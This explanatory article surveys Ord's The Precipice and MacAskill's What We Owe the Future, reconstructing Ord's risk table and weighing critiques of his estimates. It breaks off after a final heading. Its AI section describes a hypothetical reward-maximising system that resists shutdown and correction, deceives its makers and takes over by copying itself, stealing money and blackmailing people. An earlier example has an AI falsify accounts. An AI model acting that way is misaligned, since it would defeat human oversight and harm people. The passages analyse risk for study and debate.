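# The Precipice and What We Owe the Future: what the two books argued, how they were promoted and what effect they had

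## Who wrote these two books, and what ideas did they start from?

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* (2020) and *What We Owe the Future* (2022) are works of popular philosophy about humanity's long-term prospects. Toby Ord wrote the first and William MacAskill the second, both while working at the University of Oxford. Ord writes about the dangers that could permanently ruin those prospects. He estimates a one in six chance of such a disaster in the next hundred years, and ranks artificial intelligence (AI) as the largest source of that risk. MacAskill argues that people alive now should give weight to those who will live thousands or even millions of years from now. The books share most of their vocabulary, much of which predates them both.

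### Two Oxford careers

Ord and MacAskill had worked together for a decade before *The Precipice* appeared. In 2009 Ord launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to cost-effective charities. MacAskill and Ord's wife Bernadette Young, a doctor, were co-founders. Ord decided to live on £20,000 a year, which he soon cut to £18,000, and give away the rest. Effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reason to find ways of doing the most good, grew out of this society and others like it.

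Ord comes from Melbourne, where he studied computer science before philosophy. He took his doctorate at Oxford under John Broome and Derek Parfit, and at first he worked mainly on global health. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, highlights an early paper in which Ord showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by orders of magnitude, so that choosing carelessly can forfeit 99% of the possible benefit. Anders Sandberg was Ord's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and directed. Ord held a research fellowship there from 2014, wrote *The Precipice* there, and stayed until the university closed the institute in April 2024. He is now a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

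MacAskill, a Scot, studied at Cambridge, Princeton and Oxford and wrote his doctoral thesis on how to make decisions when one is unsure which moral view is correct. According to his website, he was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024 and helped to found several organisations, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours (2011), the Centre for Effective Altruism (2012) and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (2017). He now works at Forethought, a research organisation he also co-founded, where he studies how to prepare for rapid progress in AI.

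MacAskill's list of posts does not include one at FHI, though people often count him among its staff. His University of Oxford faculty page, *William MacAskill*, places him at the Global Priorities Institute, a separate centre for academic research on how to do the most good. The mistake is easy to understand because he collaborated closely with FHI, which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. He was one of seven authors of a 2014 FHI report on new technological risks, and Sandberg presents *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which MacAskill wrote with Ord and Krister Bykvist, as the culmination of a line of FHI research. The team that helped him with *What We Owe the Future* also included a former FHI intern, Leopold Aschenbrenner. The book owes a good deal to FHI's work, but it was not an FHI book in the way that Ord's was.

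### What the books contain

Bloomsbury published *The Precipice* in Britain on 5 March 2020, and Hachette followed in the United States on 24 March. The release event took place on 6 March, two weeks before Britain's first pandemic lockdown.

The Precipice has eight chapters in three parts. Part one explains why Ord thinks the present period is unusually dangerous. He dates its start to the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when humanity gained the power to destroy itself but not the wisdom to handle that power. He expects the period to last a few centuries at most, because by then humanity will have either learned restraint or destroyed itself. Part two covers natural hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, then nuclear war and climate change, and finally emerging dangers, above all engineered pandemics and AI. Part three compares the hazards by probability, recommends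 policies and describes what humanity might achieve if it survives. Appendices cover technical matters, including whether benefits should count for less merely because they lie in the future.

*What We Owe the Future* came out from Basic Books in the United States on 16 August 2022 and from Oneworld in Britain on 1 September, where it carried the subtitle *A Million-Year View*. MacAskill has said that his team contributed more work in total than he did. The book's ten chapters fall into five parts:

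| Part | Matter |
|---|---|
| I. The Long View | The case for caring about future people, and for thinking that we can affect their lives |
| II. Trajectory Changes | How moral values change, and how one set of values might become permanent |
| III. Safeguarding Civilization | Extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and long technological stagnation |
| IV. Assessing the End of the World | Whether it is good to create happy people, and whether the future will be good on balance |
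| V. Taking Action | Choosing problems, careers and donations |

MacAskill's book overlaps with Ord's less than their shared vocabulary suggests, mostly in the chapters on extinction and collapse. MacAskill gives far more space to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. He also gives far more space to history, including whether the abolition of slavery was bound to happen, which he thinks it perhaps was not.

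### The terms

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also qualify, even if it killed no one. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. *Existential risk* is the probability that a hazard, or all hazards together, will cause an existential catastrophe. The chance of a nuclear war this century could be quite high while the existential risk from it stayed low, since most nuclear wars might leave survivors who could recover.

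*Longtermism* holds that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority for people alive today, though not necessarily the only one. A longtermist might want a government to spend more on preventing pandemics than the safety of present citizens alone would justify, because a bad enough pandemic would also prevent future generations from existing. *Strong longtermism* is the more demanding view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices. On that view, a donor choosing between a hospital and research that slightly lowers the risk of extinction should decide mainly by what each does for the far future, even if the hospital is certain to save lives this year. MacAskill has defended strong longtermism in academic work, but he described *What We Owe the Future* as a book about the weaker view.

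*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. A system that could run a laboratory, argue a lawsuit and write its own software as well as skilled people do would be AGI, but a program that only plays chess would not, however well it plays. The *alignment problem* is the problem of making such a system pursue what people actually want. Suppose a company instructs an AI to raise its profits, and the AI finds that the surest way is to falsify the accounts and hide the evidence. The AI would be competently pursuing a goal that differs from what the company's owners had in mind. Ord uses *unaligned AI* to mean a capable system whose goals conflict with human interests.

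### Parfit's two wars

Both books take their moral starting point from a comparison near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who later supervised Ord. Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, since that accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

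His reason is that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. In 1984 a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would have left nearly 50 million people, enough to start again, and their descendants could have had almost all of human history still ahead of them. If the last one per cent had died too, as in the second war, none of that history could have happened. The argument assumes that the survivors would recover and that it is a loss if future people are never born. Critics of longtermism have concentrated on the second assumption.

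### Bostrom's papers, and what FHI added

Parfit had compared outcomes of a single kind of war, and Bostrom turned the thought into a category he called existential risk. The term comes from *Existential risks* (Bostrom 2002), which he published while at Yale. The paper began as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation interested in nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, his notice about the draft, Bostrom explained existential risks as "ways in which humankind could go extinct or have its potential permanently destroyed". The second half of that phrase was new, and it put the permanent loss of humanity's potential in the same class as extinction. He also argued that ordinary risk management fails for such risks, because societies usually learn safety from accidents and an accident of this sort leaves nobody to learn.

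A year later, Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of well-being, should care about safety instead of speed. He started from the enormous number of happy lives that advanced technology could one day sustain across the reachable universe. Every year of delay in getting there loses some of that potential. If the usable future lasts a billion years and every year is worth the same, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total, which is as much as ten million years of delay would lose and more than any realistic gain in speed could add.

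In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) extended the claim beyond utilitarianism. He argued that "many theories of value" imply that even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value (the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability). He also improved the classification of the risks. Ord adopted the concept and, in *The Precipice*, gave reasons to care about existential risk that apply even if a reader rejects Bostrom's calculations. He argues that an existential catastrophe would also betray the efforts of past generations and greatly harm people alive at the time.

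Much of what both authors say about AI comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Sandberg, Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own. Its argument is based on two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system need not have good aims. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that systems with very different aims will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. If both are right, a powerful system could be dangerous even though nobody built it to be. Sandberg says only that FHI "formalized" discussions already under way in the small AI safety community.

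Sandberg is less careful elsewhere. His history lists existential risk and astronomical waste among the concepts "originally invented at FHI", but the 2002 paper on existential risk appeared three years before the institute opened, and in another chapter he calls the 2003 paper on astronomical waste "pre-FHI". He warns at the outset that his account will not be unbiased. The dates support the narrower claim that Bostrom brought the founding ideas with him, and that the institute gave researchers a place to work on them and eventually developed them into a field of study.

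In its first years FHI worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The work that matters most for *The Precipice* came later, when Ord and his colleagues Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall used evidence from the distant past to set an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards wipe out a species like ours. The limit was low, which makes a strong case that most of the danger now comes from human activity. The structure of Ord's book depends on that result. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt also tied the definition of existential risk more closely to the expected value of the future.

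Longtermism drew on several sources. Ord and MacAskill coined the word around 2017 for a view whose main parts they had found in Parfit's work and Bostrom's 2003 paper. The idea of a *trajectory change*, a lasting change in how good civilisation is while it survives, comes mainly from Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis at Rutgers University. MacAskill made it one of the two main ways of improving the future, alongside preventing catastrophe. Effective altruism contributed the habit of comparing causes by how much good a given effort will do. According to Sandberg, the movement took up existential risk from FHI, and FHI began to choose its research topics by the movement's standards.

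### A survey and a case for a moral outlook

Ord and MacAskill started from these shared ideas but wrote different kinds of book. Ord surveys dangers, asking how large each one is and what would reduce it, so a reader can check his work hazard by hazard. MacAskill wanted to change how people think about future generations. When he announced the book to fellow effective altruists, he called it a sequel to *Doing Good Better*, his 2015 guide to effective giving, and "a complement to The Precipice". He hoped it would be "like an Animal Liberation for future generations", referring to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1975 case against the mistreatment of animals.

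That aim explains why *What We Owe the Future* does little to rank the problems it describes, which some sympathetic readers noticed. When one of them raised this on the day of publication, MacAskill replied that most of the book addresses people who think it is crazy to suppose that anyone can improve the long-term future. He wrote that telling people who are already persuaded what to work on first would take another few books, including one just on the size of the risk from AI.

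## How did The Precipice arrive at one in six, and one in ten for AI?

Ord gathers his estimates into one table in chapter six. Each figure is his best guess at the chance that a hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years (by about 2120).

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
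| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 |
| Total natural risk | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-caused) risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
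| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Total anthropogenic risk | 1 in 6 | 17 |
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 | 17 |

These figures cover only existential catastrophes, not lesser disasters. Ord thinks nuclear war or climate change is far more likely to kill billions of people than to end humanity's prospects for good, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) noted. He also dates a catastrophe to when humanity loses its potential, which may be long before most of the deaths, as he explained in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview published by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020). If warming passed a point of no return in 2110 and civilisation collapsed two centuries later, the catastrophe would fall within the hundred years his estimates cover.

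Ord calls the numbers subjective. In the chapters on particular hazards he reports figures that scientists would defend, such as the chance that a large asteroid will strike the Earth, and he keeps his own judgements for the table. He does not think the book's evidence should force readers to share those judgements. But he told Wiblin and colleagues that writing a whole book on these risks without giving numbers would have been almost irresponsible, because a "serious" risk might mean one in a million or something much higher.

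In the table's caption, Ord says the estimates should be treated as showing the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means a range of about 3 to 30 per cent. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, since rounding a number to the nearest power of ten changes it by a factor of about 3.2 at most. Michael Aird, a researcher who later compiled a database of such estimates, wrote in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) that he found even this margin surprisingly narrow for the subject.

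### Adding up the rows

A reader can check the total by treating the hazards as independent. The chance of escaping all of them is then the product of the chances of escaping each one. With AI at 1/10, engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks at 1/30 each, other anthropogenic risks at 1/50, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1/1,000 each, the total risk is

1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × 999/1,000 × 999/1,000 × 999/1,000) ≈ 0.178

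or about 18 per cent. One in six is 16.7 per cent, so the rows and the total agree about as well as rounded guesses can. The natural hazards and natural pandemics add only about two hundredths of a percentage point.

Without AI, the same calculation gives about 9 per cent, so AI accounts for more than half of the total. Removing both nuclear war and climate change would lower the total by less than 0.2 percentage points. The total is also sensitive to errors in the individual estimates. The corrected total would be about 6 per cent if every estimate were three times too high, and about 47 per cent if every estimate were three times too low.

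The table divides the risk by direct cause, which Ord warns can mislead people about what to work on. A war between great powers might not itself destroy humanity's potential, but it could spur weapons development and wreck the cooperation needed to handle other dangers. Ord calls such things *risk factors*. He guesses that ruling out great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century, or more than one percentage point, which is far more than all natural hazards combined. He guesses that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor, on top of its direct risk in the table. These amounts overlap with the table's rows and with each other, so they can't be added to the total.

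### Natural hazards and the survival record

Ord estimates the risk from natural hazards mainly from how long humans have survived them. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. If the risk had been 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance would be about 37 per cent, and human survival would be unsurprising. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. Longer records, such as the age of the genus *Homo* and the lifespans of other species, suggest an even lower risk. A species that can expect to last a million years faces a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century.

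This argument is especially useful because it covers natural hazards that nobody has discovered yet. Its estimate of the risk is probably too high, because humans lived only in Africa for most of their history and now live on many continents and grow many different crops.

A well-known difficulty is that survivors would always look back on an unbroken record, however dangerous their world had been, because nobody is left to observe an extinction. Ord replies that if the natural risk were high, nearly everyone who asked about it would be living much earlier than 2,000 centuries into their species' history. He admits that some theories of how observers should reason about their own existence could undermine this reply.

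The record is also much less reassuring about the collapse of civilisation. Cities, writing and law have existed for only about 50 centuries, so the same reasoning can show only that the risk is below about 2 per cent per century. For industrial society, which has lasted about two centuries, the limit is 50 per cent.

Ord bases his estimate for each natural risk on the survival record and on what scientists know about the hazard. Astronomers believe they have found all four asteroids wider than 10 kilometres whose orbits come near the Earth. The chance of a strike by one that size is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, and at most a hundredth of that in the next hundred years, because none of the four is on course to hit. Comets are harder to spot and to deflect. Supervolcanic eruptions, which throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock, are far more common. The chance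 of one is about 1 in 200 per century, so humans have probably lived through around ten of them. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes makes up nearly all of his total for natural risks. It implies that about one in fifty such eruptions would be an existential catastrophe.

### Nuclear war and climate change

Nuclear weapons are too recent for humanity's survival record to help much, but there are scientific models of a war's effects and a history of near misses. In the interview, Ord multiplied two guesses, a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century and a 2 per cent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, to get 1 in 1,000. The first guess concerns how states behave, and the book recounts how close they have come to war, especially in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The second concerns nuclear winter, in which smoke high in the atmosphere blocks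 sunlight and ruins harvests.

Ord had expected a higher figure. He lowered it partly because the researchers who now study nuclear winter, who might be expected to hold the most alarming views, do not claim that it would kill everyone. People in places such as New Zealand and south-eastern Australia could fish, and the sea would moderate the cold. Much of the remaining 2 per cent covers what the models may have missed. Scientists proposed nuclear winter only in the early 1980s, nearly four decades after the first bomb, so they may have overlooked another mechanism. A future arms race could also produce far larger arsenals.

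Climate change gets the same 1 in 1,000. Ord had hoped to show that the risk was negligible, but he found that extreme warming was harder to rule out than he had thought. The standard estimate at the time was that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and scientists gave only a two-thirds chance that the true figure was in that range. If the concentration doubles once or twice, the warming could be from 1.5 to 9°C. Burning all known fossil fuels could cause 9 to 13°C of warming.

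Even so, Ord knows of no mechanism by which such warming would cause extinction or permanent collapse. He looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and found that large areas, such as coasts and high plateaus, would remain habitable. His 1 in 1,000 comes mostly from doubt about the models. People are changing the climate at a rate that may be unprecedented in the Earth's history, and he thinks no one can be sure that scientists have thought of every consequence. For both hazards, the figure depends on Ord's judgement as well as the science. His 1 in 1,000 for other environmental damage covers overpopulation, exhausted resources and the loss of species.

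### Judging what has not happened yet

Ord's estimates for technologies that are new or do not exist yet rest almost entirely on judgement. According to *Summary of The Precipice*, a reader's digest of the book, he starts from an initial impression of how large a risk seems and then adjusts it to the evidence, whereas scientists often treat a dramatic claim as almost certainly false until someone proves it. He describes his approach as ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which a person begins with a *prior probability* and revises it as evidence arrives. With plenty of evidence, people who start from different priors end up with similar estimates. But there is little evidence about events that have never happened, so the starting point matters a great deal.

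Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, observed that Ord's estimates seemed to rise as the hazards became less familiar, and Ord agreed. A long record can show that a danger is small, and new technologies have no such record. Ord also said that his largest numbers could change the most with a little new evidence, because each is an average over a wide range of possibilities.

Ord's treatment of engineered pandemics is an example of how he reasons. The Black Death killed roughly a tenth of the world's population, but natural selection favours killing the host only when that helps a germ spread, whereas a person who designs a pathogen can aim to kill. Ord sees relatively little existential risk in research that makes existing germs somewhat more dangerous in order to study them, and more in military programmes. He expects the greatest share over the century to come from small groups that want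 to kill everyone. These groups have few resources today, but students can repeat some major advances in biotechnology within about a year, so the number of people with the necessary skills is growing quickly.

That makes it plausible that the risk is much higher than 1 in 10,000, but it isn't enough to derive the figure of 1 in 30. Ord also held back "quite a lot" of what he thinks about the worst possibilities, for fear of giving someone ideas. Readers have to take part of this estimate on trust, which he acknowledges is a problem for the whole field.

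The two remaining rows are vaguer. "Other anthropogenic risks" include dystopian governments, nanotechnology, extreme scientific experiments, microbes brought back from other planets and hostile aliens. For unforeseen risks, Ord imagines asking people fifty or a hundred years ago to name the greatest dangers of the coming century. They would have missed most of those that now worry him. He concludes that the figure should not be very low, but he said he was less able to explain why it should not be higher than 1 in 30.

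### The argument about AI

The book spends thirteen pages on the case for its one-in-ten estimate for AI, the largest for any single risk in its table. Nautilus printed a shortened version as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), and a forum user copied out the whole passage in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*. Ord calls the AI case the most speculative one for a major risk in the book, but he thinks a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one.

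Ord first considers whether anyone will build AGI. In a 2016 survey, more than 300 leading machine learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2061 and a 10 per cent chance by 2025. Ord warns that they disagreed widely and that their answers show what experts find plausible, not when AGI will arrive. He relies only on the conclusion that the field thinks AGI is more likely than not within a century.

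Ord thinks that humans, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, control their own future because of their unusual mental abilities. If they built AGI that surpassed those abilities in almost every domain, he argues, they should expect to lose that control unless they had a very good plan for keeping it. The plan might be to build a system that always obeys them, or one whose goals match theirs.

Ord explains why the second plan is hard using *reinforcement learning*, a method that trains a system by rewarding it for some results and penalising it for others. A program that plays a video game, for example, receives reward when it scores points. The designers can write the rule for giving rewards, called the *reward function*, or the system can infer one by watching an expert, as a drone might learn from a skilled pilot to avoid obstacles and reach its destination. Ord argues that neither method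 can capture human values in the near future, because those values are too complicated to write down and nobody knows how to infer all of them from a person's behaviour. People also disagree with one another and change their minds. Any near-term attempt would leave out something important, and the omission would matter more as the system became more powerful. Some developers will not even try, because they want to win wars or make money.

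If a system turned out badly, people would want to switch it off or correct it. Ord expects a sufficiently intelligent system designed to maximize reward to resist, even without fear or an urge to live, because it would collect no more reward once switched off. It would also have a reason to stop people from changing its reward function, since the change would lead to worse results as measured by the current one. It would have a reason to acquire computers, money and human helpers, which would let it earn more reward. Because people would interfere if they noticed, it would have a reason to hide all this until they could no longer stop it. This is the instrumental convergence thesis from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, applied to the leading AI methods of the late 2010s.

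Ord thinks such a system would understand that its goals differ from those of its makers, and would deceive them for that reason. In his view, sceptics misread the scenario when they joke that the system would have to be clever enough to conquer the world and too stupid to see that nobody wanted it to. The unsolved problem is how to build a system that responds to the difference in goals by changing its own.

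An AI system could take power without robots. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power mostly by persuading other people to fight for them, and a system that can produce words can do that too. In one possible route that Ord sketches, the system copies itself onto thousands of poorly protected computers so that nobody can delete it. It then takes over millions more, steals money through them, and pays, tricks or blackmails people into helping. Criminals have already done each of these things over the internet. The last stage is more speculative, and in it the system might improve its own intelligence, invent new weapons or manipulate world leaders. Ord offers this scenario as a minimum, because humans can already imagine it, and expects a real takeover to look different.

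Ord also explains why people might build AI despite the danger. Researchers disagree about how large the risk is, and those who think it is small will be the ones who go ahead. Even a developer who put the risk at 10 per cent might accept it if most of the benefits would go to the developer and most of the harm to everyone else. A government could restrain its own companies, but governments face the same temptation with each other, and checking that a rival has stopped work on AI would be even harder than checking for biological weapons.

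The argument is strongest for systems that act as agents, pursuing goals in the world. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would be much less worried about an AI that only answered questions, if nobody could or would turn it into an agent. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he later accepted that the scenario does not directly apply to language models, though people could build agents out of them. The book's version also assumes a system that pursues reward single-mindedly. A system that had several goals, or did not plan far ahead, might have less reason to resist correction.

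Ord accepts that such an AI might keep people alive because they are interesting or useful, but they would have lost control of their future for good. He writes that a "deeply flawed or dystopian future" might then be locked in forever, a danger that MacAskill's book later made central to its discussion of AI. Ord also mentions that people might gradually hand over power to AI systems or deliberately misuse them. Aird could not tell whether the one in ten includes these risks. If it does not, Ord's estimate of the total risk from AI would have to be higher.

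### From the argument to one in ten

In the book, Ord starts from the experts' estimate of roughly a one in two chance of AGI within a century. In the interview, he put the chance of keeping control of the future after AGI at 80 per cent, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of losing it. Multiplying 50 per cent by 20 per cent gives 10 per cent.

The first factor has better support, since both experts and the public give answers near 50 per cent in surveys. For the second, Ord relies on the views of researchers trying to align AI with human values, who find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. Their views are a reason for concern, but they are consistent with a figure well below or well above 20 per cent.

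Ord uses the 2016 survey to answer critics such as the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had called the worry about AI "very much a fringe argument". Seventy per cent of respondents agreed with the broad case that advanced AI might be dangerous, and 48 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Half of the respondents put the chance that AGI's long-term effects would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" at 5 per cent or more. The concern was therefore respectable, but the typical answer was only a quarter of Ord's 20 per cent. Using 5 per cent as the second factor would reduce the risk from AI to 2.5 per cent and the total in the table to about 11 per cent.

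Ord said in the interview that an estimate of 2 per cent for AI was "not all that different" from his own one in ten, because in such an uncertain field a little evidence could move a person from one to the other. He also thought it would call for much the same action. This is a reasonable defence of giving priority to AI safety, but a weaker defence of the overall one in six, which depends on his higher figure for AI.

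### What the figures assume about humanity's response

All the estimates in the table already allow for efforts to reduce the risks. Ord expects people to take AI and engineered pandemics more seriously as the technologies mature, because their power will become impossible to ignore and there will probably be some frightening near misses. If humanity went on mostly neglecting these dangers while its power grew, he would put the total risk for the century at about one in three. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets. He thinks people will remove one in time, and could remove both if they tried hard enough.

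Ord chose the lower figure for the table because a probability normally means a best guess about what will happen, and because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that spending on safety stays at its present level or keeps growing at its present rate. But he suggested that one in three might be the better headline figure, since it comes closer to showing how much risk people could remove. His one in six already includes the effect of a response that he estimates will halve the danger, so a reader who expects governments and companies to do little should start from one in three.

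## How well do Ord's estimates stand up?

Ord's claim that the present is uniquely dangerous depends on his estimate of total risk being high. If humanity faced a one in six risk every century, it would have about a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries, so the danger could not stay at that level for long. With a risk of 1 per cent per century, the chance would be about 90 per cent. A critic who accepted the lower figure might still want more work on pandemics and AI, but would have little reason to call the period a precipice. James Fodor, an effective altruist, made this point in 2020 and offered far lower figures for the two largest risks.

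### Fodor's estimates, stage by stage

Fodor complained that the book did not explain how Ord had reached his numbers, so nobody could check them. He split each disaster into stages, guessed the chance of each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the guesses. For an engineered pandemic that causes human extinction, he used five stages:

| Stage | Fodor's guess |
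|---|---|
| A pathogen that could cause extinction is biologically possible | 1% |
| Making it becomes feasible within a century | 10% |
| Someone makes and releases it | 20% |
| Public health measures fail in all major countries | 10% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% |

The product is two in a million. Ord's 1 in 30 is about 17,000 times higher.

Fodor set the first stage so low because about 7,000 survivors might be enough to keep the species going. On that assumption, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of people. Zaire ebolavirus, the deadliest infection he knew of that passes readily between people, kills about 90 per cent of those who catch it. He also argued that a pathogen's traits trade off against one another, and that Ord had glossed over this when describing work by the virologist Ron Fouchier. Fouchier's team produced a strain of H5N1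 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. Just before describing this work, Ord wrote that H5N1 kills an estimated 60 per cent of infected people, but none of the ferrets that caught the airborne strain died during the experiment.

For the later stages, Fodor noted that very few groups want to kill everyone, and that such a group would need to test its pathogen on many people without anyone noticing. Ord worries that cheaper biotechnology will put dangerous techniques within reach of more people. Fodor replied that cheaper biotechnology also helps the much larger number of people who want to prevent disease.

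Covid has since provided evidence for both sides. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord noted that the fastest vaccine before the pandemic had taken ten years to develop, but scientists had several Covid vaccines ready within a year. That supports Fodor's confidence in medicine. But Ord also thought the World Health Organization and America's Centers for Disease Control had performed worse than he expected, and that Britain and the United States had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

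Fodor's method is easier to inspect than Ord's, but his guesses have no firmer basis, and he warned readers not to take them very seriously. Errors in his five guesses would also multiply, so if each were three times too low, the product would be 243 times too low, though the corrected figure would still be only about 1 in 2,000. His calculation covers only extinction, whereas Ord's figure also includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

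For AI, Fodor gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a century, as Ord had. He then gave 10 per cent each to three further stages: that the system gains the power to dominate humanity, that it has a reason to do so, and that the result is extinction or permanent domination. Multiplied together, these probabilities give 1 in 2,000, a two-hundredth of Ord's estimate. Fodor doubted that intelligence alone brings power. Hitler and Stalin, two of Ord's examples, were not the greatest minds of their generation, and they rose by capturing institutions that other people had built. Fodor also thought Ord had assumed a system that maximises reward, although people often settle for what is good enough. He saw no reason to expect an AI in power to keep the same goals forever.

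Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the argument should not assume a reward-maximising system, but he rejected most of the rest. He wrote that if some mental ability other than intelligence lets someone dominate others, the worry applies to that ability instead, since future AI could surpass humans at it too. He put the chance that a takeover would be permanent or fatal at 99 per cent, because a system hostile enough to subjugate people would be unlikely to change its mind. Using his own numbers in Fodor's four stages, he got about 1 per cent, a tenth of Ord's figure. He then replaced the single dominant system with many systems that seize power together, which he found more realistic, and got about 8 per cent, close to Ord's figure.

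If Fodor's two estimates replaced Ord's in the table and everything else stayed the same, his total would still be uncomfortably high, at between 5 and 6 per cent. Nearly all of that would come from "unforeseen" and "other" anthropogenic risks, the rows Ord explains least.

### Garfinkel and Thorstad

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at FHI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. His earlier estimate was about ten times higher, but he lowered it after examining the classic arguments for AI risk. He said AI was the only row of Ord's table that he meaningfully disagreed with. He would probably have lowered the other human-caused risks as well, because killing virtually everyone seems very hard and civilisations have recovered from collapses before, including the one at the end of the Bronze Age.

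Garfinkel's estimate shows that a researcher could work beside Ord without accepting his numbers. Garfinkel's range would reduce Ord's total to between 9 and 10 per cent. But he thought his own figure was more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern, so the two men disagreed much less about what to do than about the size of the risk.

In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that existential risk is substantially lower than leading effective altruists believe. His first case study was Ord's estimate for climate change, and he later turned to engineered pandemics. His main concern is the burden of proof. He thinks the claim that humanity has a substantial chance of destroying its future within a century is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. In an interview, *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, he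 discussed what he calls "regression to the inscrutable", the tendency to fall back on dangers that are harder to examine when the more familiar ones turn out to be small.

Ord's table fits that description. He replies that new technologies have no long safety record to reassure anyone. He and Thorstad disagree about what to believe before the evidence arrives. Thorstad's standard protects against false alarms, and history has many, but conclusive evidence of an existential risk might come too late to be useful. Still, Ord's reply supports taking the hazards seriously more than it supports any specific number.

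### Did Ord choose one in six for effect?

Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement, makes a more personal accusation in *Selling "longtermism"* (2022). Torres writes of the one-in-six estimate that Ord "basically just pulled it out of a hat" and wanted a figure that would attract money and attention. In Torres's account, one in six is memorable because it matches the odds in Russian roulette, and it is high enough to impress governments and billionaires but not so high that they give up hope. Torres contrasts it with the futurist Bruce Tonn's estimate that the probability of human extinction is perhaps one in tens of millions to tens of billions, and argues that FHI would have struggled to raise funds with odds like those.

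Torres infers the motive from how convenient the number is, and offers no document or witness. Ord's total follows from the rows of the table, so he did not pick it separately. He has also explained the AI row as a 50 per cent chance of AGI multiplied by a 20 per cent chance of losing control. His figures for nuclear war and climate change are low, which is odd if he wanted to frighten people. Tonn's estimate covers only extinction, and it is a personal judgement too. Still, the total depends so heavily on the uncertain AI figure that this defence can't settle the matter. If Ord had put AI at 5 per cent, which was also a respectable estimate, the total would have been about 13 per cent and the comparison with Russian roulette would no longer have fitted.

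A data scientist makes a milder version of the point in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, which suggests that the right psychological impact matters more than accuracy when a probability is used in a public argument. On this view, one in six works because people might ignore 1 in 100 and dismiss 1 in 3 as raving. This explains why the number spread, but it isn't evidence of how Ord arrived at it.

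### What the number means, and whether it can be wrong

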